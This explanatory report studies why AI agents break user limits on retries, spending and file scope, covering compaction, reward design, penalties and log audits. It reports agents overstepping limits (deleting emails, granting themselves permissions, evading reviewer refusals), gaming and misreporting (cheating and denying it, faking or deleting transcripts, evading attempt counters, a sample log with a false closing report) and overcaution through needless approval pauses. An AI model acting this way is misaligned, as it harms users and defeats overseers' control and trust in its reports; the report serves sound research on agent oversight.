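The 13% figure is probably too low if the 99% is an average over many complete runs, because breaches tend to cluster in a few runs. It could be far too high if the 99% comes from a short test, which would not measure any later decline.

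### When the context grows

When a model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the result. In a long context, an instruction shares that influence with more text, so it may have less effect.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, looked for signs of this in 12 models from eight providers. Each model worked on a simulated debugging job and, on turn 2, read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every reply, namely an opening word, an incident number and a closing tag. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After between 5 and 25 turns, the user asked for a summary of the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. There were 4,416 trials, usually 30 for each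 combination of model, turn and test condition. Some of the results were:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, include incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3, no first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
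| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, add closing tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemma 4, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the results support a narrower claim. The headline fall from 73% to 33% is for one rule in one model. Most of the other prohibitions held up in the four models with results for each rule, and Qwen often left out a required tag. A general decay of prohibitions would be bad for users, because most of their limits are prohibitions, including "change nothing outside src/auth" and "at most three attempts". However, nobody has tested whether "never use bullet points" behaves like "never edit the shared library".

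Requirements may also have had an advantage in this test, because every reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas avoiding a bullet point leaves no visible trace. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from weakening attention. "Ask me if you are blocked" is also a requirement, but the agent rarely has reason to ask, so it would have few examples to copy.

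In Gamage's data, the number of tokens predicted failures but the number of turns did not. The kind of text seems to matter as well as the amount, since neutral filler that Gamage added to two models' contexts caused much less trouble than descriptions of realistic cloud tools did.

Newer models may be less prone to losing limits. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one rule to follow throughout each conversation. Replies satisfied both the rule and the current request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. After each of the 79 failures, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model there to state the rule, and it could state it in 70 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the pattern was similar when its results were excluded.

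In a longer test of the other six models, compliance fell from 94% at turn 12 to 90% at turn 50. Compliance with numerical rules was 79% at turn 50, although the models could always state the rule. The 79% figure reflects only five failures, all of which involved counting within a reply. Even so, an agent that can correctly state its retry limit won't necessarily stop when it reaches it.

### When errors build up

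If the agent records its second failed attempt at the login bug as its first, every later count will be one too low, even if it remembers the limit clearly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of such accumulating errors from the effect of a long context. Mittal gave nine models, all small or old by late 2026, the same tasks in three forms. The tasks involved up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances or editing a short piece of text. Mittal then measured how much each doubling of the number of operations reduced the odds of success.

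| Form of the task | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|
| One operation per turn, full history | 0.64 |
| One operation per turn, shortened history | 0.50 |
| All operations in one turn | 0.67 |

Shortening the history made the decline steeper, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than context length, drives the decline. On another task, in which agents followed a hidden chain by calling a tool, DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four steps but only 27% of the time with 16.

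The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because shortening the history may also have removed information the agent needed. Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are also unreliable. Mittal starts from an average success rate of 61% per step and predicts that agents will complete 42% of eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. Mittal may have averaged over models and tasks with very different success rates, which would raise the result as the uneven runs did in the calculation above.

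The measurements show that steps aren't independent. In long runs, accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a study in which coding agents repeated failed tool calls more often as the conversation grew. These repeated calls would also use up a retry limit.

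Mittal attributes failures to the number of steps rather than context length, while Gamage attributes them to the number of tokens rather than turns. The two findings conflict less than they seem, because Mittal measured whether agents completed the task, not whether they kept a limit. One wrong account balance makes later balances wrong, but a model told not to use bullet points can use one on turn 10 and still avoid them on turn 11. Both findings could be right, with Mittal's more relevant to limits that need a running count, such as attempts or spending, and Gamage's more relevant to standing prohibitions.

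Gamage suggests ending or resetting a session before the context gets too long, but Mittal warns that cutting the history makes agents less reliable. The better choice probably depends on which parts of the history are kept.

### When compaction removes the limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until told. It started deleting them anyway. According to Yue's account, which Willison quotes, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Losing the instruction may explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

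Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-120B. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. This happened in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%).

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100. No model broke a rule that was still visible in the full history. After the history was compacted into a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a closer check of 81 runs, they never broke the rule in the 18 where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary left it out.

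Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue the work. The agent GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's. This suggests that GLM-5.1 would have followed the rules if the summaries had included them. However, the summaries were unusually short, and longer ones led to fewer breaches, so the 30% figure may overstate the rate in ordinary products.

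Compaction had little effect on compliance with rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a social security number. It reduced compliance most for arbitrary local rules. "Change nothing outside src/auth" is such a rule, since a model has no general reason to leave the neighbouring folder alone.

Larger coding agents lose limits too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, because each summary drew on the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, despite explicit instructions in the harness to include constraints. However, the agents began cheating before the first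 compaction, so the omissions can't have started it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the next summary kept 81% of users' instructions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, only 17% survived, but those tests mostly used smaller models and inserted instructions into long, often stitched-together conversations. In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files don't show which folders it must leave alone.

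### When the job can't be finished within the limit

An agent may also remember a limit but break it because it can't otherwise finish the job. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes three computer-administration tasks that a documented rule made impossible. A prompt that encouraged persistence made every model break the rules more often. With that prompt, agents broke a rule in 54% of runs when the user was silent, agreed with everything or left decisions to the agent. The rate fell to 42%, about the same as without the prompt, when the user asked for the basis of each action. However, having to question every action means the user can't leave the agent to work alone.

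That experiment varied the prompt and the user's behaviour, so it doesn't show that pressure grows with each step. Pressure probably peaks late in a run, when the agent has tried the permitted options and has little budget left. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) reports that agents nearing the end of long tasks sometimes submit answers that look complete but don't meet important requirements. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools reduced compliance, especially with requirements the user stated explicitly.

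The length of a run may matter less than what the agent encounters during it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when their surroundings pushed them towards a competing value, such as security over convenience. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

### Repeating the limit

Repeating a limit is easy and helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the share of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30% to 13%. Zhu and Yuan restated rules that models had just broken, which fully corrected the problem in 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases and 75% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but reports no test. Some harnesses already repeat certain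 limits, for example through a budget countdown.

A repeated limit also has to be current. If the user says halfway through the login job that the agent may now edit src/shared, the harness shouldn't keep repeating the old ban. When Zhu and Yuan kept repeating a rule that the user had replaced, models followed the old rule in 74% of cases. The rate fell to zero once they updated the reminder.

### Storing the limit outside the conversation

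Compaction can't remove a limit that the harness stores separately and adds back afterwards. In Chen's main tests, this took about 47 tokens and cut breaches from 30% to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rules into a list. The list captured 90–95% of the rules and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. They measured compliance with two-option questions, so guessing would score 50%.

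Users can get much of this benefit by writing the limit in a project file. Saving the whole conversation to a file is less useful, because the agent has to realise that something is missing before it checks the file. Neither method helps if the agent remembers the limit and breaks it anyway.

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also moves the record of progress out of the agent's control. A program outside the model maintains it and checks the files on disk before letting the agent start the next stage. In a security audit, the agent found a hidden flaw when using this system but missed it when using three simpler ones. But this was a single task, and the system enforced steps the agent had to take, whereas most user limits forbid something.

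Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that compliance under such checks doesn't depend on context length. They assume that written instructions lose force as the context grows, without measuring it. If there are m required steps and each check fails with probability δ, compliance is:

(1 − δ)^m

The chance that a limit holds for the whole run reaches 100% only if the checks never fail. If they fail 1% of the time, the chance over 200 steps is 13% again, so a check needs to be far more reliable than the agent it replaces.

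### Checking each action

A harness can also check every action before it happens. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFEHARNESS* with a coding agent that wrote programs to control a robot arm. When the prompt told it not to touch an obstacle, the agent would restate the instruction and then hit the obstacle. The new harness rejected any route that came too close to the obstacle, and the agent had to plan another. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of simulated runs without a collision rose from 34% to 92%, and the share that completed the task from 50% to 81%.

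The harness also located the obstacle and helped the agent plan its route and grip, so the improvement can't be attributed to the check alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that the growing context weakens the written instruction, but their experiment doesn't isolate that effect. An outside check has the advantage of applying the same rule at step 200 as at step 5.

For the login job, the harness could include the user's original instruction in every request, restrict the agent to a folder and count its attempts. But it can't enforce "ask me if you are blocked" by counting, so for that limit the user has to rely mostly on how well developers have trained the agent to stop.

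## Training agents to keep limits

Developers shape an agent's tendency to stop largely through reinforcement learning. The model tries many tasks, a program or another model scores each result, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on finishing the task, training works against the user's limits on effort, retries, scope and escalation.

Suppose a finished job scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The agent has used its three allowed attempts, and a fourth has a 10% chance of working. Trying again scores 0.1 on average and stopping scores 0, so training favours the fourth attempt. It also favours an edit outside src/auth if that might get the test to pass. An agent that stops after three failures, undoes its stray edits and explains what it ruled out gets the same score as one that leaves the project broken. To change this, developers have to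 make the score depend on whether the agent keeps to the limits.

### A length limit in the reward

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to keep its reasoning to a requested length. They used 40,000 maths questions and added an instruction to each, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with a random number between 100 and 4,000. An earlier method controlled length from outside, by cutting the model off or inserting the word "Wait" to make it continue.

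The first version of L1 aims for an exact length:

reward = C − α × |N − n|

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, N is the requested number of tokens, n is the number the model generated, and α is the penalty for each token that n is above or below N, set at 0.0003.

The second version treats N as a maximum:

reward = C × clip(α × (N − n) + δ, 0, 1)

The constant δ is 0.5, and "clip" raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. Aggarwal and Welleck give the value of α only for the exact version. The table uses that value for both versions, which is an assumption.

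| Response to a request for 1,000 tokens | Exact version | Maximum version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 1,200 tokens | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

Both versions penalize overruns but don't rule them out. In the exact version, 333 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.1, so they are worth using if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the maximum version, a correct answer that runs 200 tokens over scores 0.44, while stopping at the limit without an answer scores 0. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this design because they wanted a correct answer slightly over the limit to score higher than a wrong one, and because a gradual penalty is more useful for training than a sudden cutoff. The design suits an advisory budget, but not a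 user who means $5 as a ceiling. Neither version rewards the model for reporting that it has run out of budget.

On maths questions, the average response length was within about 3% of the requested length. Individual responses varied more, since long and short ones can cancel out in the average. The exact version scored about 1% below a comparable model with no length control, and the maximum version matched that model. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 beat the outside method by 20 to 25 percentage points, partly because a cutoff often interrupts the model mid-reasoning.

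### What changes for an agent

L1's model generates every token that counts towards its limit, so it can always shorten its work. An agent's budget may also have to cover tool results, and a test run can return ten lines or ten thousand. A penalty on the total therefore penalises the agent for unexpectedly long results as well as for poor planning. This variation should average out over many runs, and the agent may learn to request shorter output, but each run gives a noisier training signal than a maths question does.

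Money and time complicate training further because prices change after training, and a command that takes a second on the developer's machines may take a minute on the user's. The effects of a decision can also appear long after the agent makes it. In the simulated warehouse that Lin and colleagues used to test agents' forecasts, goods ordered on one turn could bring in revenue four to six turns later. A score at the end of such a run gives little indication of which order was the mistake.

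Scope limits are harder still to train because no number shows how far an agent has exceeded them. With a token limit, a response of 1,200 tokens is closer to the limit than one of 3,000, and training can reward the improvement. If the user limits edits to src/auth, any edit elsewhere is unauthorised. Counting the files affected doesn't measure how bad the violation is, since changing one character in the billing library may do more harm than leaving fifty stray temporary files.

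Rare breaches are also hard to train away because they seldom appear in the training samples. L1's training method, GRPO, has the model respond to the same prompt several times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Lin and colleagues used groups of 16. If an agent breaks a limit in 5% of runs, about 56% of groups that size will contain a breach for the method to discourage, compared with under 2% if the agent breaks the limit in 0.1% of runs. Developers can provoke more breaches with tasks that tempt the agent to break the limit, but the agent may then learn to recognise the temptation instead of learning to keep the limit.

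### Rewarding an agent for giving up

An agent will stop on a hopeless job only if stopping earns something. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a simpler version of the box-pushing puzzles from their forecasting test, again with the option of answering "impossible". The model first learned from 794 worked examples, a step called supervised training, and then from this reward:

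- A correct answer of "impossible" earns 0.2.
- If the run did succeed within the budget, a forecast range earns 1.8 times its score in that test, which is higher for narrower ranges and 0 for those that miss the true amount.
- Everything else earns 0.

If the puzzle needs another 1,000 tokens, for example, a prediction of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8 and earns 1.44.

After supervised training, the model correctly told possible from impossible cases about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form. Forecasting improved less. The best compromise from supervised training produced ranges that contained the true amount 47% of the time, and the midpoints of those ranges had a median error of 49%. Adding reinforcement learning reduced that error to 28%, while the ranges still contained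 the true amount 47% of the time.

Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely. The model declared every puzzle impossible or produced answers in an invalid format. Lin and colleagues conclude that it needed the examples to learn the format. The reward may also have encouraged giving up. Let p be the model's estimate of the chance that the puzzle is possible, and q the share of the maximum reward that its forecasts earn on possible puzzles. The expected reward is then 1.8pq for a forecast and 0.2(1 − p) for answering "impossible". For a decent forecaster with q = 0.5, giving up has the higher expected reward only when p is below 18%. For a poor one with q = 0.05, the threshold rises to 69%, so a model that is still learning can earn more by giving up even on puzzles that it estimates are probably possible.

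Lin and colleagues also trained models on other tasks and report a higher reward each time. The results were less encouraging for software repairs, where the trained model was right 28.9% of the time and earned an average reward of 0.058. That is what it would earn if all its correct answers were "impossible", which earns 0.2 when correct. The model produced no ranges to score, and training seems to have taught it mainly to give up on that task. The warehouse results were much better, with 78.5% of the cost ranges containing the true amount.

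The labels are also imperfect, because Lin and colleagues marked a case "impossible" if the recorded run failed or went over the budget, even though another run might have solved the same puzzle. Training on these labels can therefore reward a model for giving up early on a solvable puzzle. It's unclear how the trained model would affect token use, because Lin and colleagues calculated their token savings of 28% to 64% from larger models without this training.

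### Setting a penalty for going out of scope

For scope, the natural approach is to subtract a penalty whenever a grader catches the agent doing something unauthorised. How large the penalty has to be depends on how often the grader catches it. Suppose the agent is stuck and can either stop, earning s, or take a forbidden step that has a chance q of finishing the job, which earns 1. If the step fails, the agent can still stop and collect s. With a penalty P and a chance d that the grader notices, the forbidden step is worth:

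q + (1 − q)s − dP

Stopping is worth s, so the agent does better by keeping the limit only if:

P > q(1 − s)/d

If q = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the penalty must exceed 0.8 when the grader catches half the breaches, and 4 when it catches a tenth. A penalty above 4 is more than four times the reward for finishing the job.

Large penalties can discourage permitted work because graders sometimes wrongly flag it as a breach. Suppose a permitted attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the grader wrongly flags one permitted attempt in ten. With a penalty of 4, the attempt is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.04. Stopping immediately is worth 0.2, so the agent learns to abandon work it was allowed to do. With no false flags, the attempt would be worth 0.44. Raising the penalty deters breaches but also discourages permitted attempts, while a more accurate grader lets developers deter breaches without that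 side effect.

OpenAI says that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose across tasks when training GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to several projects, from changes in its earliest training to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed, and it gives no reward formula or error rate for the graders.

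### Satisfying the counter instead of the limit

An agent can also learn to keep the count low without serving the limit's purpose. If training counts tool calls, the agent can put three fixes and three test runs in one script and use a single call. If it counts runs of the login test, the agent can copy the test to another file and run the copy. Combining operations can be legitimate, as when Claude does it at low effort to save tokens. That helps when the user cares about money, but it defeats a limit on attempts.

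Designers must also decide which tool calls count against the budget. Li and colleagues count a call only if it succeeds, and they limit reasoning with a separate token budget so that failed calls can't continue forever. An agent trained with only the first rule would learn that failed calls don't count. Counting every call has the opposite problem, because it penalizes the agent when a server is down.

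Some models try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested for this with Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky commands. When the reviewer refuses a command, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. Astra never did, even though, according to OpenAI, the reviewer was deliberately easy to evade and the job was impossible without evading it. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it.

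That is good evidence about rephrasing a refused command, but splitting work to stay under a numeric limit is a different trick. Researchers could test for it by allowing an agent three attempts, showing it a simple counter, and having reviewers count its real attempts from the logs. If the gap between the two counts widened during training, that would mean the agent was learning to evade the counter.

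### Limits the agent hasn't practised

A user can set a limit that no developer trained for, so it matters how well the training generalizes. On tasks outside maths, such as law-school admission questions, L1's outputs missed their target lengths by 20% to 40%. The largest errors came from high targets on general-knowledge questions, which seldom need long reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck tested only targets between 512 and 3,600 tokens, all within the range used in training, so their results don't show whether the model could keep to a target of 20,000.

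Training on a few fixed budgets may make this worse. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes reusing both L1 rewards, with about 300 training steps on the exact version and 100 on the maximum. To speed up learning, the developers chose each limit from five values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. A model trained this way gets no practice with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and might treat it as the nearest limit it was trained on.

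Forecasting carried over poorly between tasks. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models from puzzles to research questions, or the reverse, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. In two of the three cases, none of their predicted ranges contained the true amount, so the remaining reward came from answering "impossible". If what a model learns about one token budget transfers this poorly to another, it seems unlikely to help with a retry limit.

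In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes a similar weakness in training on scope, writing that grading a model's actions during reinforcement learning works well on average but is brittle in situations the training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of scope. Developers can instead try to build good conduct into the data a model learns from before reinforcement learning. But Pachocki warns that enough later training on very hard goals can teach such a model to bend its principles to fit the goal.

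Astra's results are similarly uneven. It never circumvented Auto-review, but it looked for workarounds to 19% of the barriers in OpenAI's test of warnings such as "access denied". OpenAI built both tests after training. The results may differ because Auto-review's refusal explicitly rules out similar actions, while an error message leaves the agent to work out what else is forbidden.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In one serious case, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave it every available permission in its connected accounts and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks,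 compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on Astra openly noting that it was being tested.

### Whether Astra became too cautious

Training against unauthorised actions could make an agent stop too readily, and some of OpenAI's advice to developers suggests that Astra does this. OpenAI says the model is more likely than its predecessors to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The company's migration guide includes sample prompts to reduce "unnecessary approval pauses".

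This looks like the result of an excessive penalty, but OpenAI gives two other explanations. It says it designed Astra to collaborate more, so the model fills routine gaps itself and asks the user about things that matter. If the user doesn't answer, it is supposed to carry on with sensible assumptions but wait on consequential decisions. OpenAI also says Astra follows instructions more closely, so an unclear or conflicting line in a project file can make it pause. Either explanation could account for the extra stops, even if penalties on scope had no effect.

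The guide gives no rate of unnecessary stops, so it can't show how large the problem is or whether Astra's restraint caused it. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for unauthorised actions, then give both some jobs they are allowed to finish and others where they have to stop. If the penalty causes over-caution, the copy with the higher penalty will abandon more of the permitted jobs. Human reviewers would still have to decide which stops were unnecessary, because stopping to ask a question can delay a job overnight but can also prevent the loss of a database.

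An agent that asks for permission more often may still act without waiting for the answer. In simulated hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), occasionally even though it had recognised them as automated. Rewarding an agent for asking could produce this behaviour if the grader checks whether the agent asked but not what it did next.

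Discouraging an agent from pausing unnecessarily can also weaken other limits, as with OpenAI's prompts for GPT-6.2 Astra. One sample prompt for the original Astra includes an instruction not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens", which conflicts with a user's $5 limit whenever $5 covers only part of a fix.

Early reports on Astra's successor describe models stopping too early and doing too much. OpenAI promises better results with fewer tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of models ending tasks too soon, although OpenAI believes some testers missed last-minute improvements. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds "mission creep" common and suspects that the model pursues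 whatever an AI grader would rate highly. These are impressions, and nobody has traced the reported faults to a particular reward. If they are right, though, the same model can have both faults, and developers won't be able to fix them just by raising or lowering one penalty.

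## Checking whether an agent kept its limits

The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra are impressions, and a user who wants firmer evidence can audit the agent's runs. To do this, the user writes each limit in a checkable form, logs every action and cost where the agent can't alter the record, and compares the log with the limits. A program can do most of the comparison for limits on money and files. Counting attempts takes some human judgement, and checking whether the agent followed "ask me if you are blocked" takes a lot more.

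### Keeping a record the agent can't change

The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it kept its limits, but the answer may be wrong. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on hacking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. OpenAI tests whether models falsely claim to have finished work or run checks. On coding tasks chosen to provoke such claims, GPT-6 Astra made them about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

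An agent may also try to change the record. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. They also built working prototypes for faking tool calls. In the 826-task Codex case, the agent reportedly deleted most of its logs. The harness should therefore store the log where the agent has no write permission.

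The log should record each tool call and result, the time, the cost, and the limits in force at that moment, since the user may change them during the run. It should also show whether the agent or an enforced cap ended the run. Tool calls alone aren't enough to show which files changed, because a script can change files that the command doesn't name. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by starting each run in a fresh workspace, tracking every change to the code and logging which files the agent opens. It uses these records to detect agents that tamper with their own scoring or read hidden test data.

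Task budgets are harder to audit because Anthropic doesn't return the countdown that Claude sees. Tool results count toward the budget as well as the tokens Claude writes, so an auditor reconstructing the countdown has to include both. In the security audit from the section on budgets, Claude wrote 15,000 tokens and read 4,000 tokens of results, so counting only what it wrote would miss about a fifth of the total. The harness should also log any budget figures it sends. Without them, an auditor can't tell an agent that ignored its budget from one that kept to a wrong countdown.

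### The login order, clause by clause

Before the run, the user has to settle some of the questions that the login order left open. One reasonable version is:

| Clause | Checkable version | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the failing login test | The original test passes in a clean copy of the project | The test result, and any edits to the test | Whether the login itself works |
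| At most three attempts | An attempt is one or more edits, then a run of the login test | Runs of the test that follow an edit | Copied tests and fixes abandoned without testing |
| Spend at most $5 | All model charges, including those of helper agents | The sum of the provider's charges | Very little |
| Change nothing outside src/auth | No writes elsewhere, except in a temporary folder | Every write to a file | Effects on other code, as with monkey patching |
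| Ask me if you are blocked | Ask when every remaining option needs access, permission or a fact the agent can't find | Access errors, and when the agent asked | Whether and when the agent was blocked |

The following invented log shows why the comparison needs both a program and a person.

| Step | What the agent did | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the login test, which failed | $0.20 |
| 2 | Edited src/auth and ran the test, which failed | $1.30 |
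| 3 | Edited src/auth again and ran the test, which failed | $2.40 |
| 4 | Edited src/session, ran the test, which failed, and restored the file | $3.60 |
| 5 | Copied the test to the temporary folder, edited src/auth and ran the copy, which passed | $4.70 |
| 6 | Reported a fix after three attempts, all inside src/auth | $4.90 |

The agent stayed under $5. It broke the folder limit at step 4, but comparing the project before and after the run would not reveal this, because the agent restored the file. A program that counts runs of the original test would count three attempts, but a reviewer would count four, because running a copy of the test serves the same purpose. The closing report is wrong about both the attempts and the folder.

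An AI judge can do some of the reviewing. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the tests. It compared an AI judge, hidden tests and a program that detects edited test files, and checked all three against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Whether an agent copied a test is fairly clear, but whether it was blocked often isn't, so it would be sensible to have two people review those runs separately and see how often they disagree.

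A tester can also make breaches easier to detect by planting shortcuts in the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in command-line tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. For the login job, a tester could add a settings file outside src/auth that the agent could change to make the test pass. Any change to that file would be a breach, and no one would have to interpret the agent's motives. However, this method detects only the shortcuts that the tester thought of.

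### Measures of adherence

An auditor with logs from many runs can calculate six measures. "Solvable" here means solvable within all of the user's limits.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | Runs that broke the limit ÷ runs that put it to the test |
| Size of overrun | (Amount used − limit) ÷ limit, for runs that went over |
| Early-abort rate | Solvable jobs the agent gave up on ÷ all solvable jobs |
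| Unused budget | (Limit − amount used) ÷ limit, for solvable jobs it gave up on |
| Unnecessary questions | Questions the agent could have answered itself ÷ all its questions |
| Missing questions | Decisions it should have returned to the user but didn't ÷ all such decisions |

The violation rate depends heavily on which runs the auditor counts. Suppose an agent with a $5 limit per job finishes 80 of 100 jobs for well under that amount. In the other 20, it must either stop or overspend, and it overspends in five. It breaks the limit in 5% of all runs but in 25% of the runs where it had to choose. The second figure better predicts what the agent will do on a hard job.

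The auditor should report the worst overrun as well as the average, because a few runaway jobs can account for most of the excess. Scope violations can't be measured in the same way, so a list of what the agent changed is more useful than a number.

The early-abort rate is the hardest to measure because the auditor has to know the job was solvable. In a benchmark, the tester can include a known solution that fits within the limits. For a real job, the user can run the agent again under the same limits. One success shows that the job was solvable, but repeated failures are inconclusive. The unused budget then gives some idea of how premature the abort was, since stopping with $4.50 left is usually a worse sign than stopping with ten cents left.

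### Running the same job under different limits

An agent can keep a limit by coincidence. In a paired test, the tester runs the same job several times under different limits, without changing the model, effort level, harness or starting files. These invented results show the average number of attempts by two agents:

| Limit on attempts | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
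| 10 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

If the agents were tested only with a limit of three, they would seem to follow it about equally well. The other rows suggest that the limit does not affect agent C's behavior. Wu and colleagues found a real case of this in EcoAgent-Bench, where GPT-5.4 spent little but hardly changed its choice of tools when the budget changed.

To check a scope limit, the tester can put a bug in a shared library and run the job once with permission to edit the library and once without. If the agent edits the library both times, it is ignoring the limit. If it never edits the library, the tester can't tell whether it respects the limit, because it may not have found the bug.

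*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested a written ban on cheating by giving 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. One had no ban, another told the model to solve the exercise legitimately, and the strictest also listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs without the ban and in 8.5% under the strictest prompt. They also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, which suggests that some of them looked for a route the ban covered less clearly.

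Models cheated less overall when told not to, but four cheated more. The overall drop is much more certain than the rise for any one model, because the 1,518 runs include only one for each combination of model, exercise and prompt. Each model therefore had only 23 runs per prompt, and two extra cases of cheating would raise its rate by nearly nine percentage points.

*quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* found older models sensitive to simple variations in a prompt, so a tester should try several phrasings of each limit. The tester should also try an unrelated sentence as a placebo, because such a sentence helped more than the budget did in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues.

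### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an agent breaks no limits in 300 independent runs. By the same calculation as for Astra and the planted servers, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The exact upper bound for n clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives:

| Runs without a violation | True rate could be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
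| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% violation rate may be acceptable for stray edits but not for deleted databases. At that rate, a team that runs 100 jobs has a 63% chance of at least one violation. A single violation in the 300 test runs would raise the upper bound on the rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

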